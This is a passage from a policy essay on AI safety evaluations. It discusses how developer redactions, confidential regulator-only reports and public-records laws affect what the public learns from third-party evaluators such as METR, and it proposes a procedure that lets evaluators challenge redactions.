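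A developer would struggle to challenge confidential access on speech grounds, because it would only be showing documents to a professional and not addressing anyone else. The risk to its trade secrets is also modest, since they remain legally protected when everyone who sees them has promised to keep them confidential. But evaluators can't forget what they have read, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's protocol covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should reduce the danger that an evaluator takes one developer's secrets to a new job at a competitor.

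The public benefits from this access only if the evaluator can publish afterward. Otherwise the developer gets expert advice and its customers learn nothing.

### What METR's readers could still learn

METR's November study of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up is the best available evidence of how heavy redaction affects a report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

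The public learned METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also learned that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised the evaluators. According to Brinsa, they weren't unanimous about the main conclusion.

METR could also publish one important line of evidence, from a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone with only these numbers could reasonably believe that the research had barely sped up or nearly tripled in speed.

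METR had more evidence, but it could not describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, which readers can do little to check. METR thought the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

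Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. Readers know about the missing check only because METR reported it. A developer that can refuse access may not need to redact much, so a mandate should require evaluators to list what they asked for and didn't get.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the details would hurt Anthropic commercially and help its rivals speed up.

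That reason would justify fewer redactions under the Illinois clause than under Anthropic's agreement, which let the company redact anything non-public. A detailed estimate of algorithmic progress could well be a trade secret, since it would show competitors how much there was to gain, but a general description of a bottleneck might not be. Anthropic would have to show that each redaction was necessary, although describing the redactions could be hard. METR found that it could not clearly explain some of Anthropic's past redactions without revealing the information the company wanted to protect.

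Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, whose writers saw only the company's internal risk report. In November, METR learned far more about the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Better access can lead to a conclusion that is better supported but harder for outsiders to check.

### Reports that stay with the government

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

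Byrne's answer is good because Anthropic had justified its refusal by the danger of helping other developers, who can't copy a method that only a committee reads. Anthropic may reasonably worry about leaks, or about similar requests from legislatures around the world. But under a voluntary arrangement the developer decides who sees the full report, while a statute can require the developer to give a copy to a particular agency.

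Regulator-only disclosure works only if the agency can keep the records confidential. Public-records laws let anyone request government documents, so without an exemption a competitor could obtain Larkfield's file. Illinois exempts safety incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, unredacted audit reports, auditors' working papers and whistleblowers' reports. It also restricts the internal-use summaries to officials who need to see them. California has similar exemptions for incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports.

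Federal law protects companies' confidential information fairly well without a special rule for AI. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't have to prove that releasing the information would hurt its competitive position, at least if it normally keeps that information private and the government has promised to do the same. Test results that a developer shares with a federal agency on those terms would probably stay secret.

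Under Article 78 of the AI Act, Europe's confidentiality rule, officials may request only the data strictly necessary to assess a risk or exercise their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The rule's protection for trade secrets has exceptions taken from the EU's trade-secrets directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

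In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would go further and keep the testing rules secret too, by not publishing its updated framework for voluntary tests of frontier models. Londoño (2026) objected on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Under the reported plan, the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, who the evaluators are, what criteria they use or what they find. People could then suspect political favoritism when a model passed, and so could its developer when it failed.

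Londoño accepts that the government should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but argues that this justifies only narrow restrictions, not hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for passing. This part of the argument is convincing, because publishing the general criteria would hardly burden developers. Evaluators could still keep the exact test questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

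A private test can make a model safer even if it does little for public confidence. Private government tests have already found problems that developers fixed before release. Londoño therefore goes too far in calling a framework that raises more questions than it answers "worse than no framework at all".

Reporting only to a regulator does less for the safety standards that Cotra wants, because most researchers can't criticize methods that only one agency has seen. A confidential report is also of limited use if the regulator can't act on it. Larkfield might tell the Illinois agency that an internal model is dangerous, but the act gives the agency no power to stop Larkfield from using it. From 2029 the agency must send the legislature anonymized, aggregated information about safety incidents each year. There are so few large developers that readers may be able to guess which company had a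 serious incident.

Sending a report only to a regulator is usually the safest arrangement for the developer. A compelled-speech claim is harder to win when only the regulator reads the report, unless the law requires the developer to write its own assessment of the dangers it poses. The developer's trade secrets stay protected as long as officials keep the report confidential, but customers may not even learn that it exists.

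### Letting evaluators challenge a redaction

Critics of redaction worry that developers will use it to hide bad results. Larkfield's missing sentence shows how easily that could happen, and a vague label would make it hard to detect.

The record of voluntary reviews doesn't show that Anthropic has done this. Anthropic let Jurkovic and colleagues publish their criticism of its risk report, and METR's unwelcome conclusion about accelerating research also became public. But Anthropic invited both reviews. A mandate would also apply to companies that never wanted an evaluator, and they may redact much more aggressively.

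METR's right to say when a finding depends on redacted evidence is a useful start, because it warns readers about gaps that affect the findings. A statute could go further by letting evaluators challenge a redaction before publication. Larkfield might have 14 days after receiving a draft to propose redactions and give a reason for each. The evaluator could accept them or write a short objection that Larkfield may not edit. If they still disagreed, a judge or another neutral official could read the disputed passage in private, as judges sometimes do in public-records cases.

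In the example, the evaluator would accept the cuts to the filter's design and the cost figure. It would object to removing any mention of the safety team's protest, and it would probably win. The procedure would also benefit Larkfield, because nobody could publish a real trade secret before Larkfield had a chance to object. The evaluator should publish its objections itself to avoid giving Larkfield a new compelled-speech claim.

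Neither the Illinois act nor the Massachusetts bill contains such a procedure, and even an evaluator with a legal right to object may hesitate to use it. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions, and a commercial evaluator could lose its next contract. A legislature could reduce that pressure by adopting a rule from securities law. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit. If Larkfield had to do the same after a dispute over redactions, dropping the evaluator would draw attention to the material it wanted to redact.
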